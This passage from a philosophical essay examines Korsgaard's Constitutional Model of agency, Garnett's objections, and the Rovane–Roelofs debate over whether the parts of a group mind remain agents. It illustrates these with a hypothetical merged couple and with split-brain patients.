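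However, the model does not guarantee that dissent will survive. A constitution could give Bettie every decision forever, or require the couple to erase whatever view loses. The model concerns where an act comes from, and whether a part is protected depends on what the constitution contains.

### When a mind has many bodies

Korsgaard's first argument depends on a person having one body, and she accepts that this is a fact about present technology. In the 1989 paper, she considers Thomas Nagel's idea of people who, from the age of thirty, are copied into new matter once a year. A series of such copies could carry out plans and keep up relationships, so she would count it as one person. She also holds that agents come in different sizes, and that any group that wants or needs to act as a unit must form itself into something like a person.

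Alfie and Bettie have two bodies, so if they disagree about how to spend an afternoon, one can visit a museum while the other sleeps. But they can't both sign and not sign a contract for the house in the couple's name. These clashes come from what the bodies share, such as money, a reputation or a plan that needs both of them. The more the parts' acts depend on each other, the more the parts need to reach a single decision. Two copies of a program that guard different doors have to settle who goes where, but they don't have to agree about anything else.

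Korsgaard makes a similar point about countries. She uses "nation" for people with a shared history and traditions, and "state" for citizens who have adopted ways to resolve conflicts and plan for the future. People who live in the same territory have a pressing need to form a state, and the psychological functions that share a body have an even more pressing need to form a person. A mind with many bodies falls somewhere in between, depending on how easily its parts could act separately.

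The argument from deliberation has no premise about bodies, so it applies to any mind that deliberates as a whole. If Alfie and Bettie ask "what shall we do?", they need some way of choosing that both regard as theirs. But they need this only if they ask the question, since two bodies that each act on their own desires do not need an answer.

### How much unity an agent needs

Korsgaard's 2009 book *Self-Constitution* develops the Constitutional Model into an argument that anyone who acts at all is committed to the principles of morality. Garnett, who reviewed the book, thinks it uses "unity" in two senses. An agent has procedural unity if it has some constitution, whatever its content, so that a part can speak for the whole. It has a more substantial unity if this constitution is good enough to keep the agent from falling apart. Korsgaard's argument that an agent needs a constitution concerns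 the first sense, and Garnett finds no separate argument that every agent must aim at the second.

Garnett illustrates the difference with a deliberately bad argument. The constitutions of republics separate the powers of different institutions, which is a kind of disunity. Constitutions are supposed to unify, so the constitutions of republics are defective. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of unity. Garnett suggests that agents may be more or less unified, as they are more or less clever or agile. A disunified agent would then be no less of an agent, though unity would often be worth having.

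Korsgaard's main example of a disunified person is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees an interesting book in a shop window, and goes in to look at it. Before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who takes him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without having his beer, but his head hurts too much to study. Each impulse keeps him from carrying out the one before, and Korsgaard concludes that Jeremy is almost incapable of effective action.

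Garnett answers that Jeremy has followed a principle all evening, which is to act on his strongest desire. A person with better principles could have the same evening. Suppose the book is a rare edition that Jeremy's father would love, and Jeremy hopes to win Neil's affection. He might give up each project for good reasons and still end up with nothing, because circumstances made the projects incompatible.

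Jeremy's case also makes the two models harder to tell apart. His desires fight and the strongest wins, as in the Combat Model, but he has adopted this as his rule. An auction between parts is similarly a contest held under a constitution. The models differ when the strongest part is not the one the rule favours. If Alfie could easily force Bettie's hand but stops because the decision is hers, the rule affects what happens.

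Another of Garnett's cases, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is harder for Korsgaard. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When it is time to sign the papers, she can't, and she sides with her wish to keep the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons and has no general principle that mothers should act this way. Her refusal goes against what she concluded, yet it seems to express who she is. If it is her act, an act can belong to a whole person without coming from her procedure for choosing.

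Garnett's last example, about the bonds between earlier and later selves, comes from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will one day inherit great estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He expects to grow conservative with age, so he signs a contract to give the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Korsgaard describes him as at war with himself because he treats his future reasons only as obstacles.

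The nobleman has the outside enforcer that Ngo's parts lack, and he uses it to deny his older self any say over the estates. Garnett doubts that this has to be a failure of agency. If a thoroughly good person had strong evidence that she would lose her ability to respond to moral reasons, she might have a duty to limit the damage in advance, and so to plot against her future self as the nobleman does. A mind can therefore have good reason to silence a part on some question, even though this leaves it less unified over time.

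### Whether the parts are still agents

If the act belongs to the whole, the parts may no longer be agents themselves. The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) argues in *Group Agency and Individualism* that they largely are not. List and Pettit hold that a group can be an agent while each of its members remains one, a combination Rovane considers unstable.

Rovane's argument depends on the idea of a rational point of view, the set of thoughts that together form the proper basis for an agent's deliberation. When people reason together as a single agent, some of the thoughts in their heads belong to the group's point of view and not to any member's separate one. Each member's own point of view is therefore smaller than a whole human being's. Rovane means this literally, since thoughts take place somewhere and the group's are spread over several heads. She concludes that every agent, whether it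 is the size of a group, a human being or part of one, is the product of effort and will and does not exist simply by nature.

Not every collective decision has this effect. Rovane points out that people who vote the same way often have different reasons, which will lead them to vote differently on other occasions. Their combined votes are therefore unlikely to follow the pattern of one agent's reasoning. In the political theories of Rousseau and Rawls, each citizen can work out the same basic principles alone. This leaves the citizens intact as agents, but Rovane thinks such cases barely count as group agency. On her account, a mind must reason as a whole to be an agent, rather than only count its parts' votes, and in doing so it takes over much of its parts' agency.

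Alfie and Bettie look like a clear case of the second kind. Either can move both bodies and correct both sets of beliefs, and Roelofs supposes that they are so committed to each other that the same reasons apply to both. They therefore seem to share one point of view. By Rovane's standard, they are one agent with two bodies. If they had kept some matters separate, such as their jobs, each would still have a small point of view of their own about work.

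Roelofs accepts that the couple is an agent but maintains that Alfie and Bettie are still agents. The connections that hold a point of view together can be stronger or weaker. Signals are faster and more reliable within each brain than between the two, so Alfie's thoughts and Bettie's thoughts each form a tighter cluster than the couple's thoughts as a whole. Roelofs counts each cluster as a point of view inside a larger one. This helps explain Alfie and Bettie's disagreements, which would be puzzling if the couple were the only agent.

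One objection is that people do not ordinarily count a part of an agent as another agent, just as they do not count the inner part of a rock as another rock. Roelofs replies that this is a habit of speech. If a part of a mind does everything an agent does, we learn nothing about how the mind works by refusing to call that part an agent because something larger surrounds it.

Rovane could answer that we need the concept of an agent to deal with one another, and nobody can deal with Alfie alone. Whatever one tells him also reaches Bettie, and both shape the reply. Roelofs agrees that counting Alfie separately does not help with this. But people also use the concept to explain behaviour, and to explain why the couple keeps changing its mind, we may have to mention that one part is hasty and the other careful.

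A critic might also say that Alfie is not independent enough to be an agent, because he acts on conclusions when he has only the gist of Bettie's reasons for them. Roelofs points out that everyone does this when they use words whose meaning they leave to experts, trust other people's reasoning, or carry out instructions without knowing the reasons for them.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what we can say about the part that loses. Suppose the couple signs for the house while Bettie still thinks they should wait. If only the couple is an agent, it has signed despite its own doubts. If Bettie is an agent too, someone opposed the signing, and we can ask whether she was overpowered or had accepted the rule that went against her. Preserved dissent is easier to describe in Roelofs's terms, because such dissent requires a part that keeps its own view.

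This advantage does not refute Rovane. Someone can be committed to unity without having achieved it, and an undecided person can be torn without containing two people. Roelofs admits that some ways of joining agents might leave no clusters, which would weaken the case for counting the parts. In *Why do individuals matter?*, Rovane (2006) allows that unity comes in degrees, and that people who work together achieve to some extent the unity of a single person.

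### Split-brain patients

People who have lost the corpus callosum are the closest real equivalent to Alfie and Bettie. Korsgaard concludes from experiments in which their hemispheres fail to coordinate that the brain's hemispheres are no more deeply connected than a married couple, who share the same quarters and, with luck, communicate.

Outside the laboratory, the hemispheres seem to communicate in other ways. If the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right one feels the pull and looks too. Korsgaard thinks the unity of consciousness is just this ability to coordinate activities such as looking, remembering and moving. In her view, it doesn't require a single inner subject, and losing some of it would disconcert a patient but not make them feel like two people.

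Evidence from the patients supports her claim that a shared body gives the parts a reason to coordinate, and often the means. It also shows that needing to act as one does not guarantee that the parts will coordinate. Coordination can fail when an experimenter blocks the usual signals, even though there is still only one body.

Roelofs describes the hemispheres in the same terms as the couple. Each can mostly influence the whole body, and they almost certainly have the same reasons for acting. They exchange information through the body, the surroundings and the deeper parts of the brain. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, who argues that if there are two minds in such a patient, both are rational agents, but neither knows itself as an individual. Each knows itself only as the whole patient. Each would then be thinking "we" without being aware of the other.

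Rovane's account fits the same behaviour. In daily life, the hemispheres are unified enough to make up one agent, and in the laboratory that unity partly breaks down. A defender of her view could say that the patient briefly becomes less of an agent, or becomes two smaller ones. Roelofs could say that two agents were present all along and that the experiment only stopped them from cooperating. The patient would press the same buttons and give the same answers either way.

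Cases where the hemispheres want different things would reveal more about dissent than cases where only one has the relevant information, because a hemisphere that fails to report a picture it never received has not been overruled. To find out whether a hemisphere can disagree and be overruled, a researcher would have to give both the same choice, see whether they prefer different options, and then check whether the overruled one can still affect what the patient does next.
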